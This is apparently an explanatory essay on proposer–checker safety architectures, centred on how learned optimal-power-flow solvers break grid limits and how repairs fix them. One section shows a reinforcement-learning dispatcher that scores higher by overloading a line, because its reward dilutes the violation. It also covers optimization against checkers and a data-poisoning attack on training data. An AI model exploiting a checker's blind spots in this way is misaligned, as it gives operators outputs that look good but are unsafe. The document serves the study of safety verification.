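# How much safety proposer–verifier systems provide when the proposer is optimized hard

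## How a learned proposer and a checker work together

A proposer–verifier system splits a decision between two pieces of software. The proposer, usually a machine-learning model, suggests an action, a solution or a proof. A separate checker, which many papers call a verifier, accepts, repairs or rejects the suggestion. Engineers like this arrangement because the best-performing method for a task often can't be proved correct, while testing a single suggestion can be far easier than coming up with it. Aircraft and power grids use versions of it, and AI developers use automatic checkers to train language models. It is less clear how much protection the checker gives once training or search has pushed the proposer hard towards a high score.

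### One decision from start to finish

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a simple example. A programmer has a very fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program first. A small verified routine carries out the program's moves, so the program can reorder items but cannot add, delete or alter them. The routine then checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they are, the system returns the list. If they are not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead.

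In a full decision cycle, the system reads a state (here, the unsorted list), the proposer suggests something, and the checker tests the suggestion against a specification, the written conditions for acceptance. The system then carries out the proposal or turns to its fallback, which is whatever it does after a rejection. The output is correct no matter how badly the fast program behaves, and Sha points out that even a human could do the sorting.

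In physical systems, a proposal such as a steering command can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can. Under Sha's rule for controllers, the checker instead rejects a command if it might take the system out of the region where a simple, trusted controller can keep it stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A useful checker has to test whether a safe way out will still exist after the action, so which proposals it can accept depends partly on what the fallback can do.

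In their notation, the checker is a function that takes the current state $x$ and the desired input $u_{\text{des}}$ and returns the actual input $u_{\text{act}}$, which must be safe and as close to the desired input as safety allows. The proposer can also be a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

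### From safe upgrades to shields

The design grew out of factories' fear of updating their software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never adopted a successful process improvement, partly because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not help, because the vote cancelled any upgrade made to only a minority of the copies, while a bug in an upgrade to the majority could bring everything down. Their Simplex architecture let a new controller run the equipment with a trusted safety controller in reserve. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control software, and their changes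 could improve the pendulum's control but not worsen it.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the form that became standard. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the plant. A decision module hands control to a baseline controller if the plant is about to leave its safe region within the next update period. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation (2008) treated Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated new flight controller is supposed to stay within the range that a simpler one, derived from the 747, can stabilize. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood,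 Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that additional checks at run time can replace the advance proof for the baseline controller.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar checker, called a shield, to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions both during and after learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that contain large AI models.

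### The power-grid example

Electric grids provide unusually exact evidence about such systems, because engineers can write the limits down as equations and measure by how much a proposal breaks them. The task is optimal power flow (OPF): choose the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the grid's physical limits. Engineers model the grid as a set of buses, the points where generators, customers and lines connect. In compact form the problem is

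$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{p,\,q,\,v,\,\theta}\quad & \sum_i c_i(p_i) && \text{generation cost}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & f(p,q,v,\theta;d)=0 && \text{power balance at every bus}\\
& p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\quad q^{\min}\le q\le q^{\max} && \text{generator limits}\\
& v^{\min}\le v\le v^{\max} && \text{voltage limits}\\
& |s_\ell|\le s_\ell^{\max} && \text{limit of every line } \ell
\end{aligned}
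$$

Here $d$ is demand and $p$ is real power, the kind that does useful work. Reactive power, $q$, surges back and forth without doing net work, but the grid needs it to hold up voltage. The remaining variables are the size $v$ and timing $\theta$ of the voltage wave at each bus, and $s_\ell$ is the resulting flow on a line. Most of the difficulty sits in the power balance. For real power at bus $i$ it reads

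$$p_i-d_i=v_i\sum_k v_k\,(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}+B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}),$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the difference in angle between two connected buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe the line between them. Because voltages multiply one another and the angles enter through sines and cosines, the problem is nonconvex. A solver can settle on an answer that is merely the best in its neighborhood, or find none at all.

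This full version is called AC-OPF, after alternating current. DC-OPF is a linear approximation of it, though the grid still carries alternating current. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of learned OPF methods, lists the assumptions: every voltage magnitude equals its fixed base value (1.0 per unit), angle differences are small, and line resistance is negligible. The balance equation then simplifies to $p_i-d_i=\sum_k B_{ik}(\theta_i-\theta_k)$. The approximation omits reactive power, voltage limits and losses.

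Operators accept the approximation because they are short of time. Carpentier formulated AC-OPF in 1962, and fifty years later there was still no fast and robust way to solve it, according to the *optimal power flow and formulation papers*, a series from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Power markets often clear every 5 to 15 minutes, so they rely on approximations like DC-OPF, as *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025) explains. But *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) notes that a DC solution can never satisfy the full AC equations. One common remedy is to feed the DC settings into an AC power-flow calculation, which works out the physical state of the grid for those settings without optimizing anything. According to Dan Bienstock's slides for a 2023 webinar,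 AC models are used for studies and to make sure that the five-minute dispatch is safe. Grid operation thus had a crude proposer and a more exact check before anyone added machine learning.

A learned solver could be a better proposer at similar speed. In *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a conventional solver took about 93 seconds on a 2,000-bus grid and the learned method took about 7. The comparison somewhat favors the learned method, since it ran on a graphics processor and the conventional solver ran on ordinary processors. The learned method also builds on a DC solution, and the DC solve alone took 6.3 seconds.

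A 93-second solve would fit into a five-minute market interval, but it becomes a serious obstacle when one decision needs many solves. One such decision is which transmission lines to switch off so that cheap power can flow around congestion. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to rank candidate lines. A conventional AC-OPF solver then computes whether the altered grid can meet every limit, and at what cost. The learned model does not guarantee feasibility, but it does not have to, because the system keeps only the changes that the solver confirms. On a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid with about 9 gigawatts of added data-center load, the system switched off five lines and cut generation cost by about 32% within a 50-second time limit.

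### Where the checker can stand

Engineers can use a checker before deployment to prove that no input in a stated range makes the model break a limit. The certified model then runs at full speed, without a check on each action. The proof is hard to get, however. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found the leading neural-network verifiers ineffective for a controller that must stay safe indefinitely in a complicated physical system. They instead extracted a much simpler program that approximates the network, proved the program safe, and let it overrule the network during operation.

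Their solution is a form of run-time checking, in which the checker examines every action before the system carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe. Among the grid methods that Liu and colleagues compare, one repairs a DC proposal by moving it to settings that satisfy the linear limits, and another checks AC proposals for violations and sends those that fail to a conventional solver. These checks and repairs take time at every decision, and a system that must act within ten seconds cannot use a fallback that takes ninety.

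During training, the checker's verdict can serve as the reward. The grid benchmark includes a reinforcement-learning method whose reward combines cost and constraint violations. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automatic checker grades the model's answers, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. After training, the model's outputs go unchecked unless the developers also keep a checker at run time. Alshiekh and colleagues state that even if the learner is punished for each action the shield blocks, its final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on. They also consider giving the blocked action the reward that its safe replacement earned. The learner then never has to stop proposing unsafe actions, and it depends on the shield permanently.

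### What a guarantee covers

Some checkers come with a proof, and the proof is always conditional. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who want to build AI systems around such proofs, describe one as showing that a system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to a model of the world. For a checker of single actions the guarantee is:

> For every input $x$ in the range $X$ and every action $a$, if the checker accepts $a$, then the outcome under the world model $M$ satisfies the specification $S$.

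$X$, $M$ and $S$ can each fail while the other two hold. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and the inflow is at most 2 liters a second, so their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. If the tank starts at 99 liters with the valve just opened, it may overflow whatever the shield does, because that state lies outside $X$. If somebody fits a stronger pump, $M$ is wrong. If the water scalds someone, the system still obeys $S$, which covers only the water level and the timing of the valve.

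Small errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps justifies confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the specification holds in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps.

The guarantee holds for every action $a$, regardless of where the action came from. Hobbs and colleagues emphasize this property. Engineers can therefore replace the proposer with a larger or more unusual one without repeating the proof.

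### Soundness and the two kinds of error

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that violates its own specification, given its model of the world. The designers, however, had some purpose in mind when they wrote the specification. A false acceptance happens when the checker passes a proposal that breaks the condition they intended, so a sound checker can still commit one, as the scalding water shows. A false rejection is the refusal of a proposal that was in fact fine. (The more common term "false positive" invites confusion here. To an alarm engineer it means a needless alarm, while in work on language models it usually means a wrong answer that passed.)

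Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm first, do not interfere second, and prevent collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues explain this ranking with one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, after which it could not prevent any collisions.

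The AC-OPF solver in the line-switching work is more likely to wrongly reject a proposal than to wrongly accept one. Anyone can confirm a state it finds within all limits by putting the numbers back into the equations, but if it finds no such state, the search may have failed even though one exists. In FERC's tests, several nonlinear solvers failed to converge from some starting points.

### Three forms of hard optimization

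Optimizing a proposer hard means putting strong pressure on it to score well. Training applies this pressure by changing the proposer itself. If the reward depends on passing the checker, and the checker wrongly passes a certain kind of answer, the proposer learns to produce more answers of that kind.

Giving the proposer more tries, without changing the proposer itself, makes a false acceptance more likely. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of being falsely accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$, that is 0.1% for one try and about 63% for a thousand.

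The most direct pressure on the checker comes from an attacker or algorithm searching for proposals that pass but should not. Testing is weak evidence that the checker will withstand such a search, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn, an adversary may always turn out to be better at finding dangerous inputs than the people who ran the tests.

How these pressures affect safety depends on the kind of assurance behind the checker. A checker's measured error rate depends on the proposals used to test it, and optimization changes the proposals. A proof over all actions doesn't have that weakness, but optimization can still push the system into situations the proof doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues guard against one such case by capping the number of power lines the search can switch off. Their solver models only the steady state of the grid, and engineers typically check its dynamic stability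 beforehand, for the normal layout and a few close variants. Without the cap, the search could find a cheap layout whose stability nobody had checked.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limiting optimization pressure by using safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing against them further. The limits in OPF meet that condition, but the cost objective still favors cheaper settings after every limit is satisfied. The cheapest settings are often at or very near a generator or line limit, where a small prediction error is enough to violate it.

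## How often learned power-flow solvers break grid limits on their own

Most learned OPF solvers learn by copying those cheapest settings. Researchers vary a grid's demand at random thousands of times, run a conventional solver on each version, and train a neural network to predict the solver's settings from the demand. Training lowers the loss, which here is the average squared difference between the network's settings and the solver's. The loss doesn't include the grid's limits, so they affect training only indirectly, through examples that all obey them.

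For AC-OPF, the neural network usually supplies only part of the answer. In Liu and colleagues' standard AC pipeline, it predicts the generators' real power and voltage. A power-flow calculation then computes the rest, including the output of one "slack" generator, which makes up whatever real power the others leave missing. Developers can clip the network's own outputs to their allowed range, but this can't keep reactive power, line flows or the slack generator's output within limits, because the power-flow equations determine them.

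### Putting the limits into the loss

The obvious remedy is to make violations count during training. Let $\hat y$ be the network's answer, $y$ the solver's answer, and $\nu_c(\hat y)$ the amount by which $\hat y$ breaks limit $c$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\|\hat y-y\|^2+\sum_c \lambda_c\,\nu_c(\hat y).$$

In the simplest version, the developer fixes the weights $\lambda_c$ in advance. With multiplier updates, training raises the weight of any limit the network keeps breaking, by a rule such as $\lambda_c \leftarrow \lambda_c+\rho\,\nu_c$, where $\rho$ is a step size. In a third approach, the network also predicts the "shadow prices" of the limits. At an optimum, the settings and these prices satisfy a known set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. One condition is that a limit can have a nonzero price only if the solution sits exactly on it. The loss then includes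 optimality residuals, which measure how far the network's predictions are from satisfying these equations.

All three approaches discourage violations without ruling them out. Suppose that exceeding a limit by $\nu$ saves $a\nu$ in cost and adds a penalty of $w\nu^2$. The total change, $-a\nu+w\nu^2$, is lowest at $\nu=a/2w$, so some violation remains for any finite weight $w$. A penalty proportional to $\nu$ removes this violation once its weight exceeds $a$. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, above a similar threshold for the weight of a logarithmic penalty, an optimum of the original problem also minimizes the penalized one, at least locally. The paper adds that a solution of the penalized problem need not satisfy the original limits.

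Even with well-chosen weights, training lowers the average loss over many examples, so a few of them can still have large violations. The penalty applies only during training, so it can't correct an infeasible answer to a new demand.

Liu and colleagues use a DC penalty in which each line contributes the square of its loading, minus one, with no cutoff at zero. As written, the negative term of a lightly loaded line can cancel the positive term of an overloaded one.

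Bhan and colleagues describe a problem that no choice of weights can fix. The allowed settings of an AC grid can form separate regions, and a small rise in demand can make the cheapest setting jump from one region to another. A neural network is a continuous function, so its output has to cross the gap between regions, where no setting is allowed.

### Near-optimal cost with broken limits

Liu and colleagues released their benchmark in October 2026 because earlier studies had used different grids, data and metrics. They compare 11 methods for DC-OPF and 12 for AC-OPF on test grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses. For each grid, they use 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with demand varying around its base value with a standard deviation of 12%. They measure the error in predicted generation, the gap between the dispatch's cost and the solver's optimum, computing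 time, and limit violations. For each kind of limit, they average the worst violation from each test sample, so most of their figures measure the size of violations rather than their frequency.

One of the methods is plain linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between demand and generator settings. On the 300-bus DC grid, its average cost gap was -0.003%. But the worst generator in each sample was on average 0.444 per unit outside its range (about 44 megawatts on the usual 100-megawatt base), and the worst line was overloaded by nearly 5%.

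Cost doesn't reveal such errors because it is a single total for the whole grid. Suppose two plants produce power at $20 and $21 per megawatt-hour on a grid that costs $200,000 an hour to run. Shifting 50 megawatts from one plant to the other changes the hourly cost by $50, or 0.025%, but can push much of that power through a line that was already full. The benchmark's cost gap is also a signed average, so samples that cost too much offset samples that cost too little.

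Low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a solver stays within grid limits either. For *LUMINA*, a benchmark and grid foundation model from Argonne National Laboratory, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on larger and larger grids, with a million samples for each. Between the 118-bus and the 500-bus grid, the solution error fell from 0.013 to 0.006, while the violation score, which they had adjusted for grid size, rose from 0.69 to 15.4. The power-balance equation suggests how this can happen. The flow on a line is roughly $B_{ik}(\theta_i-\theta_k)$, so if $B_{ik}$ is 100, an error of 0.01 radians in the angle difference shifts the flow by 1 per unit, or 100 megawatts.

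Penalties help in many of these experiments, but not all. Jin and colleagues trained one network on 30- and 57-bus grids and tested it on a 118-bus grid. Adding penalties with multiplier updates cut its violation score from 12.26 to 0.907. For a different network, trained and tested on the 30-bus grid, the same change raised the score from 0.007 to 0.105.

Microsoft's GridSFM is also a foundation model. It is a single network pretrained on 54 grids, and users can adapt it to their own. Bhan and colleagues report a cost error of 2.45% across the pretraining grids. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) checked the open version's raw predictions against the full AC equations on two synthetic grids. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 solved examples from a 2,000-bus Texas grid, its median cost gap was 0.44%, but 24.1% of its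 predictions overloaded a line, and supply and demand at the worst bus typically differed by 89 megawatts. With 1,000 examples, the cost gap rose to 1.36%, while the share of predictions with an overload fell to 17.9%.

On a 500-bus South Carolina grid, every version of the model overloaded at least one line in every case. No prediction on either of the two grids tested broke a voltage or generator limit, which clipping can enforce. The test is demanding because the model's developers recommend using its output directly only when exact feasibility isn't required. For other uses, they pass the output to a solver or a correction step.

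Failure rates like these depend heavily on how strict the test is. In the AC tests by Liu and colleagues, all 1,000 predictions of the penalty-trained network failed the constraint screen on each of the three grids, including the 30-bus grid, where the average violations were small. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) trained four network designs with penalties on a 500-bus grid and found no prediction that satisfied every limit to within $10^{-6}$ per unit. That tolerance is 100 watts on a 100-megawatt base, far stricter than any operator needs, but the predictions missed it by a wide margin. For the simplest network, the worst power imbalance in a typical scenario was about 21 per unit, or 2,100 megawatts, although this figure is the worst result across 53 equivalent descriptions of each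 scenario.

### Cheaper than the optimum

Some methods learn without solved examples by directly optimizing cost and penalties for breaking limits, so a lower cost can offset a larger penalty. On the 30-bus DC grid, the reinforcement-learning policy tested by Liu and colleagues produced dispatches that cost 24.5% less than the optimum, which is possible only by breaking at least one limit. The generators stayed within their limits because the policy could only choose settings within them, but the most overloaded line carried on average about 33% more than its rating.

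The reward shows how training could arrive there. It is

$$r=-\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(C/C_s)\right]-\frac{e}{1+e},$$

where $C$ is the generation cost, $C_s$ is a fixed cost scale, and $e$ adds up the average violation of each kind of limit. The averaging dilutes a serious overload on a single line. Suppose that one of the grid's 41 lines runs 33% over its rating and the others are fine. Measured as a fraction of the rating, the average overload is then 0.8%, and the penalty term is about 0.008. If the cost starts at half of $C_s$, a saving of 24.5% adds about 0.05 to the reward, six times what the overload takes away. Under these assumptions, overloading the line is the better-scoring choice.

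The size of the violations varies from grid to grid. On the 118-bus DC grid, the same method came within 0.03% of the optimal cost and overloaded the worst line by about 2%. On the 300-bus grid, its cost was 4.8% below the optimum, and it overloaded the worst line by 73%. Liu and colleagues trained all methods with the same protocol and did not tune each one exhaustively, so a better-tuned policy might produce smaller violations.

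They also ran into the problem while reproducing NGT, an existing method that trains a network on cost and physical residuals. The original version calculated cost from the network's raw outputs, so dispatches outside the generators' limits had "spuriously low cost". For instance, a plant running at minus 50 megawatts can appear to earn money. When they clamped the outputs to their limits before computing the cost, every output beyond a limit cost the same, so the cost term gave training no signal for bringing them back within range. They then extended the cost curve so that it pushes outputs towards the allowed range. Even with this fix, NGT's AC dispatches on the 30-bus grid cost 30.5% less than the reference solution and overloaded the worst line by 56% on average.

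A dispatch that costs less than the reference is therefore a reason to check the limits. For DC-OPF, any non-negligible saving proves a violation. For AC-OPF, the saving may occasionally be genuine, because the conventional solver may have missed the cheapest solution. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, ran such a solver from five starting points on a 14-bus grid and found solutions that were on average 7% cheaper than those from a single start. A dispatch that costs more than the reference can also break limits. On the 118-bus AC grid, the reinforcement-learning policy's dispatches cost 3.8% more than the reference and still overloaded the worst line by 11%.

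Training a network to copy solved examples leaves little room to lower generation cost further. Jin and colleagues' networks were already within 0.1% of the optimal cost. When they added an explicit cost term to the loss, generation became even cheaper, but violations of grid limits rose.

### Demand outside the training range

All of these results except the tests on unseen grids are for demand similar to the training data, where networks do best. To test how much this matters, Afrin and Ardakanian trained three kinds of network on the 14-bus grid, with every load within 10% of its base value. They tested each network on 1,000 ordinary cases and 1,000 of each of four unfamiliar kinds. They ran a full power-flow calculation on every dispatch and counted those that stayed within all limits, allowing for small numerical tolerances.

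| Test demand | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved between regions | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

On a grid this small, an unaided network can be almost perfectly reliable when demand resembles its training data. The physics-informed neural network (PINN) had the AC equations built into its training, yet it failed more often than DeepOPF under two of the shifts and at least as often under the others. FSNet did much better, but part of its success comes from a correction step that searches for feasible settings every time it runs.

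Liu and colleagues applied a harsher shift to the 118-bus grid. They trained the networks under typical conditions and tested them, without retraining, on a published version with heavy demand, congested lines and different operating limits. The prediction error of the plain AC network, the most accurate unaided network under normal conditions, rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. On average, its slack generator was about 17 per unit, or 1,700 megawatts, outside its range, and the worst line carried more than twice its rating. The dispatches also appeared to cost 25.5% less than the optimum. Methods with penalties, multiplier updates or optimality residuals had violations of the same magnitude.

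Part of that collapse was unavoidable because the plain network takes only demand as input, so it had no information about the new operating limits. In a milder test that kept the original limits and roughly doubled the spread of demand, the plain network's error rose to about 1.5%, and the typical error, violation or cost gap across the AC methods about doubled. Under the heavy-load shift, only two methods kept violations low, and both correct the network's proposal with an optimization step at run time.

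A learned solver's answer can change even when the physical grid stays the same. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair rewrote grid files in equivalent ways, for example by changing the order of the rows, and compared the predictions. Reordering the rows changed the cost implied by GridSFM's predictions by a median of 23.4% of the optimal cost. They traced much of this sensitivity to how the software prepares its input, including an indexing bug. A conventional test set would not reveal the sensitivity because it stores each scenario in only one format.

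### More data and corrupted data

More training examples improve accuracy faster than they improve feasibility. Liu and colleagues trained methods on 1,000 to 35,000 examples from the 118-bus grid and fitted curves of the form $m(N)\propto N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is an error or a violation. For the plain AC network, $\alpha$ was -0.555 for the error in generation but only -0.154 for reactive-power violations, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 32% and the violations by about 10%. If the curves held, halving the error would take about 3.5 times as much data, and halving the violations about 90 times as much. The second figure is very rough because the violation data scatter widely around the curve and a 90-fold increase is far outside the tested range. Even with 35,000 examples, reactive power was the largest violation for every AC method tested.

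One likely reason is that the plain network's loss covers only real power and voltage. The method with multiplier updates also predicts reactive power and penalizes violations of reactive-power limits. Its violations of those limits fell faster, with an exponent of -0.361.

Penalties offer little protection if the training data are wrong. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) simulates an attacker who tampers with the demand data used to train DC-OPF solvers for a 200-bus grid. The attacker knows the dataset and roughly how the neural networks are built, and shifts each demand value by up to 75% in the direction that most increases the loss. For a penalty-trained network, the attack increased the average distance between the solver's answer and the nearest dispatch that obeys all the limits from 0.06 to 29.95. For DC3, which takes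 a limited number of correction steps towards the allowed region, the average distance grew from 0.10 to 33.26.

A third method, LOOP-LC, had no violations before or after the attack. It converts every network output into a point inside the allowed region, using a calculation that the corrupted examples cannot change. The attack still raised its average cost error from 3.8% to 11.0%. The experiment used only 200 samples, and an operator might notice demand values that are off by 75%. Agah and colleagues argue that such changes were hard to spot in their data because most values were very small.

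## Repairing a proposal before it is used

A checker that finds a fault in a proposal can also try to fix it. The most direct fix is projection, which replaces the proposal with the nearest point that meets every modeled constraint. If $\hat p$ is the proposed set of generator outputs, and $\mathcal F(d)$ is the set of all outputs that satisfy the constraints at demand $d$, the repaired dispatch is

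$$p^\star=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal F(d)}\tfrac12\|p-\hat p\|^2.$$

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and two generators can each produce between 0 and 60. The network proposes (70, 30), which meets demand but puts the first generator 10 megawatts over its limit. Clipping that generator to 60 would leave customers 10 megawatts short. Projection must keep the total at 100, so only points $(p_1,\,100-p_1)$ with $p_1$ between 40 and 60 qualify. Their squared distance from the proposal is $2(70-p_1)^2$, which is smallest at $p_1=60$, so the repaired dispatch is (60, 40).

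This calculation does not include cost. If power from the first generator costs \$30 per megawatt-hour and power from the second costs \$20, the repaired dispatch costs \$2,600 an hour, while the cheapest allowed one, (40, 60), costs \$2,400. Projection also leaves every allowed proposal unchanged, however expensive it is.

If demand rises to 130 megawatts, $\mathcal F(d)$ is empty and no repair exists, because the two generators can produce at most 120 megawatts between them. The system then needs another response, such as starting a third generator or shedding at least 10 megawatts of load, which means disconnecting some customers. Somebody has to decide beforehand which customers lose power, because the projection formula doesn't determine this.

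### Projection on the linear model

In DC-OPF every constraint is linear, so the allowed settings form one convex region, with no gaps or dents. The region contains exactly one point nearest to any proposal, and standard solvers find it reliably. Liu and colleagues repair the proposals of their penalty-trained network this way. Their constraints cover the generator limits, the balance of supply and demand, and the flow on every line.

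The projection reduced violations to numerical precision on all three grids. Prediction and repair together took about 1 millisecond on 30 buses, 4.5 on 118 and 11.3 on 300, while the network alone took less than half a millisecond. The repair made the dispatches somewhat more expensive. On the 300-bus grid, the average cost gap rose from 0.02% to 0.56%.

A conventional DC solver took 15, 420 and 3,326 milliseconds on the same grids, so the network with repair was 15 to 294 times faster. That probably overstates the network's contribution. DC-OPF finds the cheapest point in the same region where projection finds the nearest one, and the two problems are about the same size, so much of the 294-fold difference is likely to come from the software used to solve them.

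### Repairs under the full AC equations

The allowed region of an AC grid has no such simple shape, so finding the nearest allowed point is roughly as hard as AC-OPF itself. The repair step that Chen and colleagues use shows how close the two problems are. Their solver minimizes

$$w_p\|P-\hat P\|^2+w_v\|V-\hat V\|^2+w_o\,c(P)$$

subject to all the AC constraints, where $\hat P$ and $\hat V$ are the network's proposed real power and voltages and $c$ is generation cost. Setting $w_p$ and $w_v$ to zero turns this back into ordinary AC-OPF. The network supplies only a reference point that steers the search.

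Cheaper repairs exist, but they fix less. In DC3, a method from Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), the network outputs only some of the variables. A completion step computes the rest from the equality constraints, which on a grid means running a power-flow calculation. A correction step then reduces the violations of the other limits by gradient descent. *SOMTP* (2024), a paper on planning robot movements, gives a compact form of the update:

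$$p\leftarrow p-\gamma\,\nabla_p\,\|\max(0,\,g(y))\|^2.$$

Here $p$ is the network's part of the solution, $y$ is the completed solution, $g(y)$ is how far it exceeds each limit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The completed variables change with $p$ so that the equations stay satisfied.

In the two-generator case with 100 megawatts of demand, the network would choose only $p_1$, here 70, and completion would set $p_2=30$. The squared violation of the first generator's 60-megawatt limit is $(p_1-60)^2$, and its gradient at 70 is 20. With $\gamma=0.1$, the first step leads to (68, 32). Each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation, so after ten steps the first generator is still 1.1 megawatts over its limit. Donti and colleagues accordingly describe DC3's solutions as approximate, and they note that both completion and correction can take a lot of computation.

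The method has worked less well on larger grids. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* that DC3 met every limit on a 57-bus grid but broke about four limits per case on an 89-bus grid. On a 189-bus grid, its correction step needed more memory than their graphics processor had. Chen and colleagues could not train a DC3-style method from scratch on a 9,241-bus grid, because the untrained network proposed settings for which the power-flow calculation found no solution.

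Another partial repair deals only with reactive power. At a generator's bus, the power-flow calculation normally holds real power and voltage fixed and computes how much reactive power the generator must supply. If that amount exceeds the generator's limit, the repair fixes reactive power at the limit, lets the voltage vary, and runs the calculation again. The second run can push the voltage out of range or require more reactive power from another generator. Liu and colleagues' version does not apply the repair to the slack generator.

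Their reactive-power correction took 18 to 37 milliseconds. On all three grids, the average reactive-power violation was larger with the correction than with the plain, unrepaired network. On the 30-bus grid, it was 0.359 per unit, compared with 0.004 for the plain network. The two methods use separately trained networks, so the correction may not have caused the difference, but it left many of the violations it was meant to fix.

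The most thorough repair in the benchmark is a full solver run. The system feeds the network's settings into a power-flow calculation, tests the result against the limits, and calls a conventional AC-OPF solver if any test fails. Because every proposal failed, the solver ran for all 1,000 test cases on each grid. This repair took about 233 milliseconds on the 30-bus grid, 564 on the 118-bus grid and 1,553 on the 300-bus grid.

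On the two smaller grids, the recovered dispatches matched the reference solutions almost exactly. But the benchmark's conventional solver needs only 67 and 433 milliseconds on those grids, so adding the network made the system slower. On the 300-bus grid, recovery was nine times faster than the conventional solver, which took 14.1 seconds. It is unclear how much of that speedup is due to the network, since Liu and colleagues describe recovery as an ordinary AC-OPF solve and don't mention starting it from the network's prediction.

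Recovery also failed on 108 of the 1,000 cases on the 300-bus grid. Unlike the 130-megawatt example, these cases all had a valid dispatch. The benchmark keeps only demand patterns that a conventional solver has solved. When recovery fails, the software returns the original dispatch, which the check has rejected. This seems to explain nearly all the remaining violations. Reactive-power violations averaged 0.041 per unit with recovery and 0.374 for the same network without it. The ratio is about 11%, close to the 10.8% of cases in which recovery failed. A real control system would need a better fallback, such as a safe dispatch worked out in advance.

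A safe dispatch of this kind can also make the repair itself much faster. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, move a faulty proposal $\hat f$ along a straight line towards a point $f_{\text{safe}}$ that is known to meet all limits:

$$\tilde f=f_{\text{safe}}+\kappa\,(\hat f-f_{\text{safe}}),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le 1.$$

The routine tests the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint passes, the search continues in the half nearer the proposal. Otherwise, it continues in the half nearer the safe point. In the two-generator case, with (50, 50) as the safe point, the search settles on $\kappa=\tfrac12$, which gives (60, 40) again. The routine needs no optimization solver, and it can always return a valid answer because the safe point, $\kappa=0$, is valid.

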